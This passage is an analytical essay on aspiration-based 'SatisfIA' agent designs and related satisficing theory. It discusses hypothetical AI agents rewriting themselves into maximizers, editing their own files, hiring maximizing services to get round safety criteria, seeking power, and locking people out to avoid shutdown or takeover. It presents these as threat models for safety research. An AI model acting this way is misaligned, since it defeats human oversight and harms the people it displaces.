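Simon wrote few equations that a planner could use. The SatisfIA algorithms are mathematically closer to other work of the period. In 1956 the statistician David Blackwell published a theorem about repeated games in which each round gives the player several kinds of payoff at once, such as apples and euros. The player wants the average payoff over all rounds to approach a given convex set, whatever the opponent does.

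Blackwell proved that for a closed convex set this is possible exactly when the player, if told the opponent's random strategy in advance, could always respond with an expected payoff inside the set. In practice, the player doesn't need to be told. Whenever the average payoff so far, x, lies outside the set, the player finds the nearest point y in the set and draws a boundary through y at right angles to the line from y to x. The player then chooses an action, possibly at random, whose expected payoff lies on this boundary or on the far side of it from x, whatever the opponent does.

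The proof is short. Let D_n be the distance from the set after n rounds and r the next payoff. Writing out the new average gives

(n + 1)² · D²_{n+1} ≤ n² · D²_n + 2n · (x − y)·(r − y) + |r − y|².

The player's choice makes the middle term zero or negative on average. If |r − y| never exceeds some number B, each round adds at most B² to the expected value of n² · D²_n. After n rounds the expected squared distance is therefore at most B²/n, so the typical distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

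With one quantity, the method amounts to common sense. A robot with a target average of four apples a trip buys two packs of three whenever its average is below four, and one pack whenever it is above. It might bring home three apples, then six, then three, for an average of exactly four. It doesn't have to randomize. If a merchant sometimes hands over a short pack, the robot makes up for it later as far as the market allows, without having predicted it.

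Both Blackwell's player and the SatisfIA agent aim for a convex set of average payoffs without preferring one point in it to another. Blackwell's player doesn't need probabilities for what the opponent will do, but it corrects the observed average over many rounds, so its method is no use for a task that happens only once. The SatisfIA agent plans the expected result of a single task and relies on knowing the probabilities.

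### Goal programming

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the early 1950s, as Simon did, developed a method for meeting several targets in business planning. It later became known as goal programming. For each quantity f_i with target g_i, the planner introduces a shortfall n_i and an excess p_i, neither of them negative, such that

f_i + n_i − p_i = g_i.

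A linear program then minimizes the weighted sum of the unwanted shortfalls and excesses. If both are unwanted, the target is two-sided, as it is for an aspiration-based agent. The idea fits a remark in Simon's 1955 paper that if a plan only has to exceed a given payoff, this requirement is one more linear inequality, so the usual feasibility test will find a good enough plan.

The robot that should buy three apples and spend €3 shows how the methods differ. It can buy nothing, six ordinary apples for €3 or six organic ones for €9. If each apple and each euro off target adds one penalty point, these options have penalties of 6, 3 and 9. Goal programming applied to single purchases therefore always selects the six ordinary apples. The SatisfIA agent runs its lottery over all three options, which meets both targets exactly on average, although no single trip meets both. Goal programming would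 find the same lottery if it could choose probabilities and the targets applied to averages.

Goal programming still minimizes the deviation from its targets, and it returns the closest solution when the targets are out of reach. It also needs weights, at least when the goals conflict, to set how large a miss in apples is as bad as a miss of one euro. A SatisfIA agent needs no weights to meet its target, but people have to make the equivalent judgements when they choose the target set.

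### Levels that climb, and levels that guide a search

Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published aspiration adaptation theory in 1962 to describe how firms decide, and Selten later developed it further. In the theory, a firm has several goals that it doesn't convert into a common unit, each with a target level that moves in steps. If the firm can meet all its current targets together, it tries to raise the most urgent one by a step, and if it can't, it lowers the one it is most willing to compromise on. A firm might raise its profit target from 10% to 12%, find that 13% is incompatible with its market share, and try for a larger share instead. It stops when it can't raise any target by another step.

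This is closer to Simon than to SatisfIA, because the firm sets its own levels and has no complete world model. The end point also differs from SatisfIA's. A firm that raises its levels until none can go higher finishes at the edge of what is feasible, which is where a SatisfIA designer would least want a powerful agent.

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2012), in *Modeling agents based on aspiration adaptation theory*, tested whether people decide like this. They asked one group how they would solve two fairly simple optimization problems and had another group write programs to solve them. They then studied people negotiating over five and six issues, with each other and with automated negotiators. The overwhelming majority of the people and programs used key elements of the theory, even where the programmers could have implemented an optimal solution.

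The result partly supports the theory as a description of people, since they used some of its elements but didn't follow all of it. It also shows that programmers were building aspiration levels into software agents well before SatisfIA. Rosenfeld and Kraus recommend this for agents that should simulate people or deal with them realistically, not as protection against agents that optimize too well.

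In the 1980s Andrzej Wierzbicki and others put aspiration levels into software that helps people make decisions. The user states an aspiration level for each objective, the program proposes a solution, and the user can then revise the levels and try again. Colleagues had applied the approach to energy supply and the European gas trade by the time Wierzbicki reviewed it in *Aspiration-Led Decision Support Systems* (1991).

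The program proposes the option that scores highest on a function measuring how well each option does relative to the levels. A common version of this function adds the smallest surplus over any level to a small multiple of the sum of all the surpluses. Suppose a household wants three apples and €2 left over. One stall offers exactly that, while another offers five apples and leaves €3. The smallest surplus is 0 at the first stall and 1 at the second, so the program proposes the second. A SatisfIA agent with three apples and €2 as its exact target would meet that target perfectly at the first stall and could not always go to the second.

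The user sets the levels from outside, as in SatisfIA, but they only determine the direction in which Wierzbicki's program optimizes. He titled an earlier paper *A mathematical basis for satisficing decision making*, which shows how far "satisficing" had moved from Simon's meaning, in which a chooser looks for something good enough and stops.

### How direct the descent is

Of the 18 works that Dima and colleagues cite, only two appeared before 1989. One is a theorem from 1962 about random directions, which they use to estimate how much work it takes to find reference policies. The other is Simon's 1956 paper, which they cite for the term "satisficer" when they discuss the case where a target has no effective upper limit. They don't cite Simon's 1955 paper, although it has closer parallels to their work, including goals with several components. They also don't cite Lewin, Blackwell, Charnes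 and Cooper, Selten or Wierzbicki. In their introductory post, the SatisfIA members list quantilization, satisficing, Decision Transformers and active inference as related ideas, and call the Decision Transformer the closest existing aspiration-based design they know of.

The missing citations suggest that the designers were not consciously continuing the older work, but they don't prove that nobody in the project knew it. Heitzig works on game theory and may well have come across Blackwell and Selten.

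The vocabulary comes from Simon. Satisficing inspired the project's first learning agents, which had a two-sided target in response to Armstrong's warning about satisficers. So the idea reached the project through a debate in AI safety that had already changed its meaning. The only link to Lewin is through Simon.

The planners combine Bellman's equations with convex geometry, and their proofs don't depend on Simon's work. They are linked to Blackwell only indirectly, through a 2019 learning method that Miryoosefi and colleagues based on his theorem and named after the idea of approaching a set. Dima and colleagues cite that method as similar to their own, but they use a different construction. As far as the citations show, goal programming, aspiration adaptation and Wierzbicki's systems are parallels rather than sources.

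The designs stop at a target because a higher score might be harmful, a reason that neither Simon nor the others discussed here gave for stopping. Calling the designs a revival of satisficing is therefore mostly misleading, since they keep the name and the distrust of utility functions but little else.

The designers could still use the uncited work. Blackwell's method can keep an average on target in a repeated task without a correct world model. Wierzbicki's procedure lets users relax an infeasible target by revising their levels after seeing what is possible.

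## Can an agent avoid maximizing, and stay that way?

Simon and the SatisfIA designers both distrust utility functions, but some critics hold that every consistent agent maximizes some utility function, even if its designers don't describe it that way. Other critics accept that an agent may not maximize at first, but expect it to turn itself into a maximizer or build one.

### What consistency requires

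Yonatan Cale raised the first objection when Heitzig published his research agenda, commenting that an agent that isn't optimizing anything is not a coherent concept. If an agent never makes a circular series of trades that loses it something and gains it nothing, he argued, then some utility function describes its goal. He thought it more useful to ask which function that is.

In a money pump, an agent trades in a circle and loses money. Suppose a robot prefers pears to apples, oranges to pears and apples to oranges, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A trader can swap the robot's apple for a pear, the pear for an orange and the orange for an apple. The robot then has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can start over.

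John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general result in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives three axioms for preferences among prospects, which are lotteries over possible consequences. The agent must be able to rank all prospects without circles. If Q ranks between P and R, some lottery over P and R must be exactly as good as Q. And if P is at least as good as Q, this must remain true when the agent mixes both with the same third prospect in the same proportion, a condition called independence. An agent that satisfies all three ranks prospects by

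V(P) = Σ p_i · u(x_i),

where p_i is the probability of consequence x_i and u is its utility function.

The theorem is about preferences and doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats it as a misunderstanding to think that someone walking to a shop for soap should compute the expected utility of every turn on the way. The theorem also doesn't require preferences to stay the same over time. Another participant in Heitzig's discussion pointed out that a person may buy Pepsi this week because it is cheaper and Coke next week because of a good advertisement.

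An agent with a target for its average result violates independence. If it wants four apples in expectation and cares about nothing else, six apples for certain and two apples for certain are equally unacceptable. Suppose each option is mixed half and half with two apples for certain. The first mixture averages four apples and is acceptable, while the second still gives two and isn't. Independence would require the two mixtures to be equally good, so no utility function over numbers of apples represents this goal.

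An agent with an aspiration of four apples would accept a coin toss between six apples and two, since the average is four. If its aspiration stayed at four after the toss, it would pay a cent to exchange either result for four apples, which it could have had for nothing at the start. The SatisfIA algorithm instead updates the aspiration to six or two after the toss, so the agent keeps what it has and can't be exploited in this way.

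Philosophers call sticking to an earlier plan in this way "resolute choice". They disagree about whether it is rational when the agent would no longer choose the plan from scratch, and about whether an agent must be able to rank all its options. An agent that can't compare two jobs can still avoid a sure loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

Heitzig argued that people with inconsistent preferences are certain to lose money only if they act on those preferences mechanically, and that a real person can walk away from a trader who is exploiting them. Another participant replied that anyone who lets others exploit them without limit isn't competent enough to be a threat. That reply is plausible for an agent that meets many clever traders, but it only gives the agent a reason to remove exploitable patterns from its behaviour. The agent can do that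 without acquiring the kind of utility function that makes people worry about maximizers.

### Behaving like a maximizer and being one

Heitzig's main reply was that a function which describes an agent need not have produced its behaviour. Take any deterministic program P that turns an input x into an output P(x), and define

f(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and f(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

For any program, one can construct a function f that the program's output maximizes for every input. This is true of a chess program, a pocket calculator and a robot that always buys one pack of apples. In Heitzig's sense, an agent is a maximizer if it searches for a maximum, but here f was constructed to fit an existing program, and nobody searched for its maximum. Similarly, one can often construct a reward function for which a learned policy is optimal, although the learning process never used that function.

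The function f is also useless for prediction, because we have to know what the program does before we can write f down. A utility function that counts paperclips, by contrast, lets us predict that the agent will want more steel, factories and time. The objection is worrying only if the function that fits an agent is of this second kind, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

Cale tested the distinction with a paperclip maximizer that pauses for one second in every hundred. Heitzig didn't classify this agent, but under the project's definition it is still a maximizer. The pauses slightly reduce its performance, but whenever it is working, it searches for the action that yields the most paperclips.

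The two also disagreed about whether people have utility functions. Cale suggested that they do but follow them imperfectly, and that habits such as gambling away all one's money make a poor safety feature. Heitzig asked what "have" means. It could mean that the value of a person's life is measurable in principle, or that the brain stores a valuation and imperfectly maximizes it. Heitzig wanted evidence for either claim. It could also mean that an observer can interpret the person's behaviour as maximizing. Economists use this "as if" argument, which applies to any behaviour if the function is flexible enough.

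Heitzig's reply refutes the claim that non-maximizing agents are impossible, but it doesn't show that they are safer. A machine that looks up a paperclip maximizer's actions in a table does no search, yet it is as dangerous as the maximizer. How an agent chooses affects safety only by changing what the agent does.

### The optimizations inside the designs

The planners themselves use a good deal of optimization. The algorithm by Dima and colleagues solves linear programs, searches for reference policies, and calculates disordering potential from the most disorderly policy available.

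Heitzig's distinction covers these steps to different degrees. The linear programs are the easiest case because they adjust sets and probabilities without favouring a larger or smaller Total. But they are harmless only if the free candidate isn't chosen by a strict search. If the agent always picked the action with the lowest safety loss and then made it as likely as possible, the two steps together would amount to minimizing the loss under a constraint.

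The agent finds the most disorderly policy by maximizing over what happens in the world. It uses this policy only as a warning and never follows it, so the agent isn't a maximizer under the project's definition, which requires it to carry out the action it finds. But the agent still holds a detailed plan for causing as much disorder as possible, and a single sign error in the code would make it prefer positions in which that plan works best.

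Reference policies are harder to defend, because the agent sometimes follows them. If the household asks for six apples in expectation, the single-metric planner finds the policy with the highest expected Total and carries it out, which is maximizing. The designers can reply that the number of apples is not a proxy for utility, but this defence depends on what the metric means to people. The algorithm is the same whether or not the metric is a proxy for utility.

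The softmin rule raises a different problem, because it is mathematically equivalent to maximizing the entropy, or randomness, of the choice minus β times the expected loss. The designers permit this, since they let an agent optimize a function that depends on more than the state or history of the world. Read literally, this exception is far too broad, because it also permits an agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips plus the entropy of its policy. Given a choice between an action that yields 10 paperclips and one that yields 1,000, that agent would choose the 10 about once in 10^430 decisions.

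The distinction between maximizing and seeming to maximize is sound, but it doesn't divide agents into safe and unsafe ones. For softmin agents, the difference is a matter of degree, which β determines.

### Armstrong's self-improving satisficer

Stuart Armstrong's argument, from *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong compares two worlds:

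E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if the same agent only satisfices U).

The inequality holds because the maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes takes another. (Armstrong makes an exception for worlds where others punish maximizers.) Any strategy good enough for the satisficer would therefore also be good enough if a maximizer took over. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself into a maximizer is simple, the satisficer can reach its target level more easily by rewriting itself.

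The argument doesn't quite support its title. It shows that becoming a maximizer is one acceptable action, but unless the satisficer values ease, it has no reason to prefer that action to other acceptable ones. A commenter gave a case in which the satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer with a level of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her level. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

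Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she judges each decision separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy, she would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips, but then she would already behave like a maximizer in this game.

An aspiration-based agent plans ahead in this way. Its feasible range before the toss is 8.5 to 9. With a target of 8.75, it aims for 9.5 after winning and therefore refuses the first prize half the time. Turning itself into a maximizer would give it 9 on average, which is above its target. Becoming a maximizer therefore no longer automatically counts as success when the target is two-sided, which resolves Armstrong's objection.

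The answer is incomplete, because the agent could rewrite itself half the time and otherwise commit to accepting the 9 paperclips, which also averages 8.75. More generally, an agent can follow a maximizing policy and add deliberate inefficiency to bring the average down. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and an expected utility between 0.8 and 0.9 is acceptable. A policy that achieves 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise is then acceptable, even if it uses extreme means to achieve the 1.

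The *Satisficer* index on the forum LessWrong lists another post by Armstrong, from March 2015, called *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*. This title describes the difficulty better than the earlier title, because an aspiration level alone doesn't determine which acceptable action a satisficer takes.

### When the goal becomes certainty

Armstrong's satisficer needs an expected number of at least 9 paperclips, so a 1 in 10^100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips would satisfy it. An agent whose utility rises with each paperclip up to the ninth and then stays flat would reject that gamble and make nine. This agent fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but its problem is that it still maximizes expected utility.

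Since more paperclips don't help this agent, it can only improve its score by becoming more certain that it has enough. Miles argues that bounded utility functions in general give an agent an incentive to make success as likely as possible, and that it may take extreme actions for tiny gains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence* about an AI that has to produce exactly one million paperclips. It can never rule out that it has miscounted or has false memories, so it always expects more from further checking than from stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the chapter, describes the result as "infrastructure profusion", in which the AI redirects most resources to infrastructure at people's expense.

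Even here, a limited goal gives some protection. If the agent is already 99.9% certain of success, extreme measures can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so it will reject any plan with a greater risk of ruining the task. An agent with an unlimited goal might accept a 99% risk of failure for a chance at a vastly larger prize. The protection fails when the agent is powerful enough that extreme measures carry almost no risk to the task.

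*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* proposes time limits. An AI told to deliver milk as soon as possible might fetch it and then use the whole planet to confirm the delivery, but if the task is to deliver milk within ten minutes, later checking can't change the result. The proposal also covers repeated goals, such as making an exact number of paperclips every year, because seizing the world's resources to recount this year's paperclips could provoke human resistance and endanger next year's production. A deadline stops the endless checking, but it doesn't limit what the agent does during the ten minutes, and the argument about resistance works only while people can resist.

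The SatisfIA planners also have a deadline, and they are designed for an agent that always knows the state of the world, so the doubts in Bostrom's example can't arise. They could arise in the versions the designers plan for partly observed worlds. Heitzig's answer to Miles therefore relies on users specifying an acceptable probability of success well below 100%, so that meeting the aspiration doesn't become an optimization problem "through the backdoor". An agent that needs a 95% chance of success has no reason to raise its chance from 99.9% to 99.99%.

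How much this helps depends on what ordinary effort achieves. Suppose the tea-making butler succeeds 97% of the time with ordinary care and needs 95%. It can then simply make tea. But if ordinary care succeeds only 94% of the time, and the one available improvement is to cut off the neighbours' electricity so that the fuse never blows, which raises the probability to 99%, the butler has to do this on one day in five:

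4/5 × 94% + 1/5 × 99% = 95%.

An agent that maximized its probability of success would cut off the neighbours every day. The threshold makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. So the required probability has to be well below what the agent can achieve by acceptable means, not just below 100%. Whoever sets it needs to know roughly what probability those means can achieve.

A range from 95% to 100% also permits maximizing but doesn't require it. An upper limit of 97% would rule it out, but a butler that could succeed every time would then have to spoil the tea at least 3% of the time. People would be unlikely to accept deliberate failure in making tea, and even less likely to accept it in surgery.

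### Handing the errand to a maximizer

An agent that doesn't maximize can still get another agent to maximize. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one participant thought this more likely than the agent turning itself into a maximizer, because a simple and effective way to reach a target level is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The helper may keep gathering resources after its builder has reached its target.

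The SatisfIA designers acknowledge in a footnote to their introductory post that a rule against maximizing would have to become a rule against causing other agents to maximize, which they place beyond the project's present scope. Their formal framework makes delegation easy to overlook. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* explains that an action may consist of giving a subtask to another agent, which the planner then treats as part of the environment.

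Suppose the household wants four apples in expectation, and the robot can also hire a shopping service. The service is a powerful AI agent that maximizes the probability of delivering exactly four apples, and it will threaten merchants or block other customers if that helps. The robot's world model records only where the robot is and how many apples it gets, and in this model the service always delivers four. The feasibility interval for hiring the service is therefore the single value 4, so the robot can meet its target exactly by hiring it every time.

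The safety criteria don't help in this case. They even favour the service:

| Action at home | Extremity of aspiration | Variance of the Total | Disordering potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, then buy one or two packs | 0.11 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Take public transport | 1 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Hire the service | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower values count as safer. The extremity is 0 because the interval has zero width, which makes the action-aspiration's relative position in it 0/0, and the designers set this to 1/2, the middle. The variance and disordering potential are 0 because the service is perfectly reliable. One would expect a capable maximizer to be reliable, so criteria that reward predictable results will tend to favour delegating to one.

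The two-sided target does rule out some kinds of delegation. If the service instead collected as many apples as it could and returned with 600, the robot couldn't hire it every time. But the robot could hire the service with probability 1/150 and stay at home otherwise, which also averages four apples.

A more detailed world model would help, because the robot could then have targets for the merchants' stock or the number of complaints. These extra targets would restrict what the service can do but would not rule it out, since it could still maximize the probability of meeting all of them at once. Using divergence from a default policy as a criterion would be a better safeguard if people never hired such services, because hiring one would then make the divergence infinite. If people often hired them, a default policy learned from people would hire them too.

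The designers mention a rule against causing others to maximize, but it would be difficult to write. Heitzig argues that one can't recognize a maximizer from its behaviour alone, so the robot would have to know how the service makes decisions, but its world model contains only the probabilities of what the service will do. The rule would also need a limit. A merchant who tries to earn as much as possible is a maximizer, so a robot forbidden to cause any maximizing might not be allowed to buy apples.

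### Keeping the design

An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its way of making decisions even when it could change it. Trying to ensure this by requiring a satisficer to stay satisfied could lead it to disable itself. The discussion of Armstrong's post describes an agent that, once its expected utility reaches a set level, must never let it fall below that level. At that point the agent would blind itself or switch itself off so that bad news could no longer lower its expectation. A SatisfIA agent doesn't have this incentive, because its aspiration falls after bad luck. When the bus is late, the robot's aspiration drops to no apples, which it has already met.

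Nothing in the design gives the agent a reason to stay as it is, though. The programmers hard-code the decision rule so that training can't change it, but an agent with access to its own files might be able to edit them. If the world model included this as an action, the agent would evaluate it like any other, only by its effect on the present Total. It would ignore the effects on later tasks, even if the edited agent maximized in all of them.

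Indifference to becoming a maximizer is not enough to keep an agent from becoming one permanently. If every decision gave a softmin agent the option to rewrite itself as a maximizer, it would probably do so eventually and stop choosing by softmin. A filter could remove such actions if the agent recognized them. Otherwise, people have to prevent the agent from changing its program, and safety then depends on the computer's security rather than on the aspiration.

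The theorems can't establish whether the agent stays a non-maximizer, because they assume the agent is separate from its environment. The designers call this a simplification and leave agents that are part of their own environment to future work. A proof that the agent stays a non-maximizer would need a world model that includes the agent's program as something its actions can change.

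## Would such an agent still seek power or do harm?

An agent that never turns into a maximizer still needs the means to reach its target. The robot can't bring home apples if it has been switched off, and it can't buy them without money. Power, meaning the ability to bring about many different outcomes, helps with almost any goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it.

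The argument that an agent will seek power because resources help it reach its goal is weaker for an agent with a target than for a maximizer. A maximizer can nearly always use more money or time, but a robot that can already get the four apples it was asked for gains nothing from owning the market. Owning the market wouldn't stop it from meeting its target either, so the target alone doesn't determine whether the robot will seek power.

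### What the power-seeking theorems count

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Going right is the powerful move because it keeps two outcomes open instead of one.

Turner and Tadepalli take a goal, swap its values among the outcomes in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting goals would lead an agent to make each move. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, there are six versions of the goal. A maximizer goes left only in the two versions where death is worth 10, and chooses survival in the other four.

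Their satisficer chooses with equal probability among all outcomes that reach a threshold. If the threshold is 3, for example, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 qualify, and death is never more likely than survival. In the two versions where death is worth 0, the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits qualify, so it is equally likely to die or survive.

The general theorem compares a set A of options that the agent has without power with a set B that it has only with power. B contains n copies of A if swapping the labels of outcomes can turn A into n separate parts of B while leaving the agent's full set of options unchanged. The appendix to the full version of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. For every utility function, at least n times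 as many of its permuted versions make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A as do the reverse.

This covers maximizers, minimizers, softmax agents, satisficers and some quantilizers. Turner points out that it also covers an agent that picks a plan only if its expected utility is exactly 1, which is a two-sided target. In one of his toy examples, n was 10^182.

The theorem doesn't show that any of these agents values power. In the Pac-Man example, the probability of death, averaged over the six goals, is 1/3 for the maximizer, for the satisficer, and for an agent that ignores its goal and draws one of the three outcomes at random. Survival is more likely than death because two of the three outcomes require it.

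Drawing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moves at random soon gets eaten, while one that has picked a random final outcome usually has to stay alive to reach it. The tendency to seek power therefore depends on competence. Turner and Tadepalli argue that the learning algorithm DQN shows no such tendency in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, because it can't find its way out of the first room whatever its reward. A planner with a correct world model could find its way out.

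The theorem requires B to contain a copy of A, not just more options. Suppose going right offers only two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other with the chances reversed. B then has two options but contains no copy of A, because death is certain on the left and neither fruit is certain on the right. If the values are 10, 9 and 0, the better gamble is worth 7 when death is worth 9. A maximizer therefore prefers death in four of the six versions, the two where death is worth 10 and the two where it is worth 9.

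The count also gives equal weight to every permutation of the values, but people don't choose goals that way. The household wants its robot to count apples, and most permutations of that metric would be useless to anyone. Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence that arguments for an AI catastrophe depend on.

### Choosing by safety criteria instead of at random

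Heitzig replied to Turner's claim in a discussion of the SatisfIA project. He said he had seen no formal proof that every rule based on expected utility has this tendency, and that the informal argument seemed to assume the agent chooses uniformly at random among acceptable policies. His designs choose using explicit safety criteria instead, so he didn't see how the argument applied to them.

The proof is in the appendix, and it allows agents that don't choose uniformly, such as a softmax agent, which favours options with higher expected utility. But it requires that two options with the same expected utility be equally likely to be chosen, which is close to what Heitzig suspected. This follows if the choice depends only on expected utilities. Safety criteria are meant to make such options unequally likely, as when the robot has several ways to average four apples and prefers the steadiest.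 The theorem about expected utility therefore doesn't cover the SatisfIA designs.

Turner and Tadepalli also prove a more general theorem that doesn't involve expected utility and requires only that the agent be retargetable. This means that whenever a goal makes the agent favour A, n permuted versions of that goal make it favour B, and no two goals share a version. Whether an agent with safety criteria meets this condition depends on the criteria and on how much leeway the target allows. The Pac-Man example shows how much can change, if the agent has to pick a single outcome and can't mix several.

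| Rule | Goals favouring death | Even chances | Goals favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Get 5 to 10, choosing at random | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Get 5 to 10, preferring less power | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Get 5 to 10, preferring more power | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Get exactly 5, with any criterion | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A wide target and a criterion against power reverse the tendency, so this agent can't be retargetable in the required sense. With an exact target, only one outcome qualifies, so the criterion has no effect and the count is the same as for a maximizer. A criterion that happens to reward power makes the agent survive in all six versions, which is worse than maximizing if survival stands for something people don't want.

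Turner accepts exceptions of this kind. One of the paper's examples, a "stubborn" agent that always goes left whatever its goal, isn't retargetable. Turner's list of ways to avoid the theorems' conclusions also includes decision rules with a built-in bias towards the less powerful options, such as imitating people.

It is still unclear which row of the table describes a SatisfIA agent. The disordering potential criterion should push the agent towards less power, because this criterion favours positions from which the agent can bring about fewer futures. Criteria that reward predictable results could push it towards more power, since a robot that nobody can interrupt gets more predictable results. Heitzig wanted to add criteria that directly measure the agent's resources and control at each step. Counting all the states an agent could reach is too slow in a large world, so his group was looking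 for approximations that can be calculated step by step. Nobody seems to have proved that any combination of these criteria prevents power-seeking when the target leaves room for it.

If an agent needs a great deal of power to reach its target, it will seek that power, whatever criteria it uses to choose among the policies that reach the target.

### Mismatched goals

Seth, a commenter on Heitzig's research agenda, called maximization a red herring. He thought the core problem was highly competent agents whose goals differ from ours, and that instrumental convergence applies to any goal. Heitzig agreed that power would also help an agent that doesn't maximize, but he had not yet seen a formal argument that it would seek power as often as a maximizer. Turner's theorem comes close to such an argument for agents that choose at random among acceptable plans, but not for agents with effective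 safety criteria.

Heitzig also argued that the problem of mismatched goals can't be solved, because people's goals conflict and no AI system can match those of everyone it affects. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection. Two neighbours who quarrel over a hedge both want to stay alive and have clean air, whereas an AI system could have a goal that conflicts with what nearly everyone wants. Seth suggested giving an AI the goals that people share, which would avoid that kind of conflict but wouldn't resolve the conflicts between people.

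Seth then limited the objection to AIs with unbounded goals, arguing that an AI whose goal is to make a billion paperclips would be much less dangerous than one that makes as many as it can. The first AI might eliminate humanity to improve its odds of finishing, but it might also decide that its best chance was to improve the paperclip business. This position is quite close to that of Heitzig, whose agents have bounded goals and a required probability of success below 100%. Seth shared the intuition that not maximizing makes a good outcome more likely, but didn't want to leave humanity's future to chance.

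### When the target itself is harmful

A comment on the project's introductory post imagines an AI that wants a few trillion paperclips and no more. The main danger is conflict with people, who may shut the AI down if they learn of its plan. The surest way for the AI to finish is to take away their ability to stop it. The quantity is a smaller concern, since a trillion paperclips at about a gram each weigh a million tonnes, less than a tenth of a percent of the steel the world produces in a year.

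As with the tea-making butler, requiring a success probability below 100% gives little protection if the agent can't reach that probability by acceptable means. Suppose people would stop the agent half the time, and locking them out would raise its chance of success from 50% to 99%. An agent that needs a 95% chance would have to lock people out about 92% of the time, which is hardly better than a maximizer.

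Heitzig answers that the system should refuse the task, because making a trillion paperclips probably interferes with other people's foreseeable goals. In his view, an AI system gets its goals directly or indirectly from a task that some authorized person has given it, so a conflict between the AI and humanity is ultimately a conflict between people. He wrote that a design feature for rejecting such tasks still has to be found. It would be a large addition, because the agent needs some knowledge of human values to tell which tasks conflict with people's goals, and the present criteria deliberately don't rely on such knowledge. His assumption that goals come from assigned tasks fits the planners, whose targets a user types in, better than it fits a trained network that may have picked up goals nobody gave it.

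For the most powerful systems, Heitzig suggested that some form of human jury approve the AI's plans, as in the Open Agency Architecture proposed by the researcher davidad. He expected such a jury to reject almost every goal of the form "as much as possible" and to approve mainly goals with a target. He wanted to find out how an agent could meet an approved target fairly safely. On this view, the aspiration-based design doesn't have to deal with bad goals by itself.

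A jury would have trouble judging what the planner will do, though, because the planner chooses its actions as it goes. The jury would have to approve a target together with all the behaviour the algorithm might choose to meet it. Heitzig has said that people could check a learned policy before use if it is simple enough to understand. If it is more complex, another AI might try to prove it unsafe.

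He also argued that picking a policy at random isn't good enough even for an approved task, because unsafe ways to meet a goal may not be rare. Suppose that out of 10,000 possible plans, 9,900 accomplish nothing, 50 do the job harmlessly and 50 do it by seizing resources. Only 0.5% of all plans are harmful, but half of those that do the job are. An aspiration-based agent considers only policies that meet the target, so in this example a random pick would be harmful half the time, and the safety criteria have to find the harmless half. Turner made a similar point about quantilizers, noting that people would probably rerun one until it did something interesting.

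### Giving an AI what it wants

A 2026 proposal applies the idea of "enough" to AI systems that have picked up unintended preferences in training. Under the proposal, developers would satisfy a preference that is easy to satisfy, such as a wish for high scores from a grader, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. Refusing to do so would give the AI a reason to work against them.

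Suppose an AI wants reward, and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 99% as much to it as the best it could ever get. The developers promise it this reward after every task in which they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. Taking over then appeals to the AI only if

probability of success > 0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep their promise.

If the agent is 90% confident, it needs about an 89% chance. If cooperating gave it only 30% of what it wants, a 27% chance would be enough.

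This works only if the AI's wants can be fully satisfied. If it also has an ambitious goal, that goal may determine its behaviour once its easily satisfied wants are met. The AI might also become lazy, or not reveal what it wants. When the proposer tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own.

The proposer acknowledges that there is still a high risk of AIs taking control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity, even if their unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, its chance of success exceeds any threshold below 100% in the inequality, and it may trust the developers less than it trusts itself.

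SatisfIA would build the limit into the decision rule instead of hoping that training produces it. An agent that can already meet its target can't do better by taking over, however likely the takeover is to succeed. But if taking over is also a way to meet the target, only the safety criteria count against it, and an extremely capable agent has more such ways available. So the proposal and the designs both become less reliable as the AI becomes more powerful, though for different reasons.

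### From targets to human power

Heitzig describes moving from "multi-criterion satisficing" to formalizing the empowerment and disempowerment of people. Turner's theorem is about the agent's own power, whereas the newer work measures the power of the people around the agent and makes that the agent's objective.

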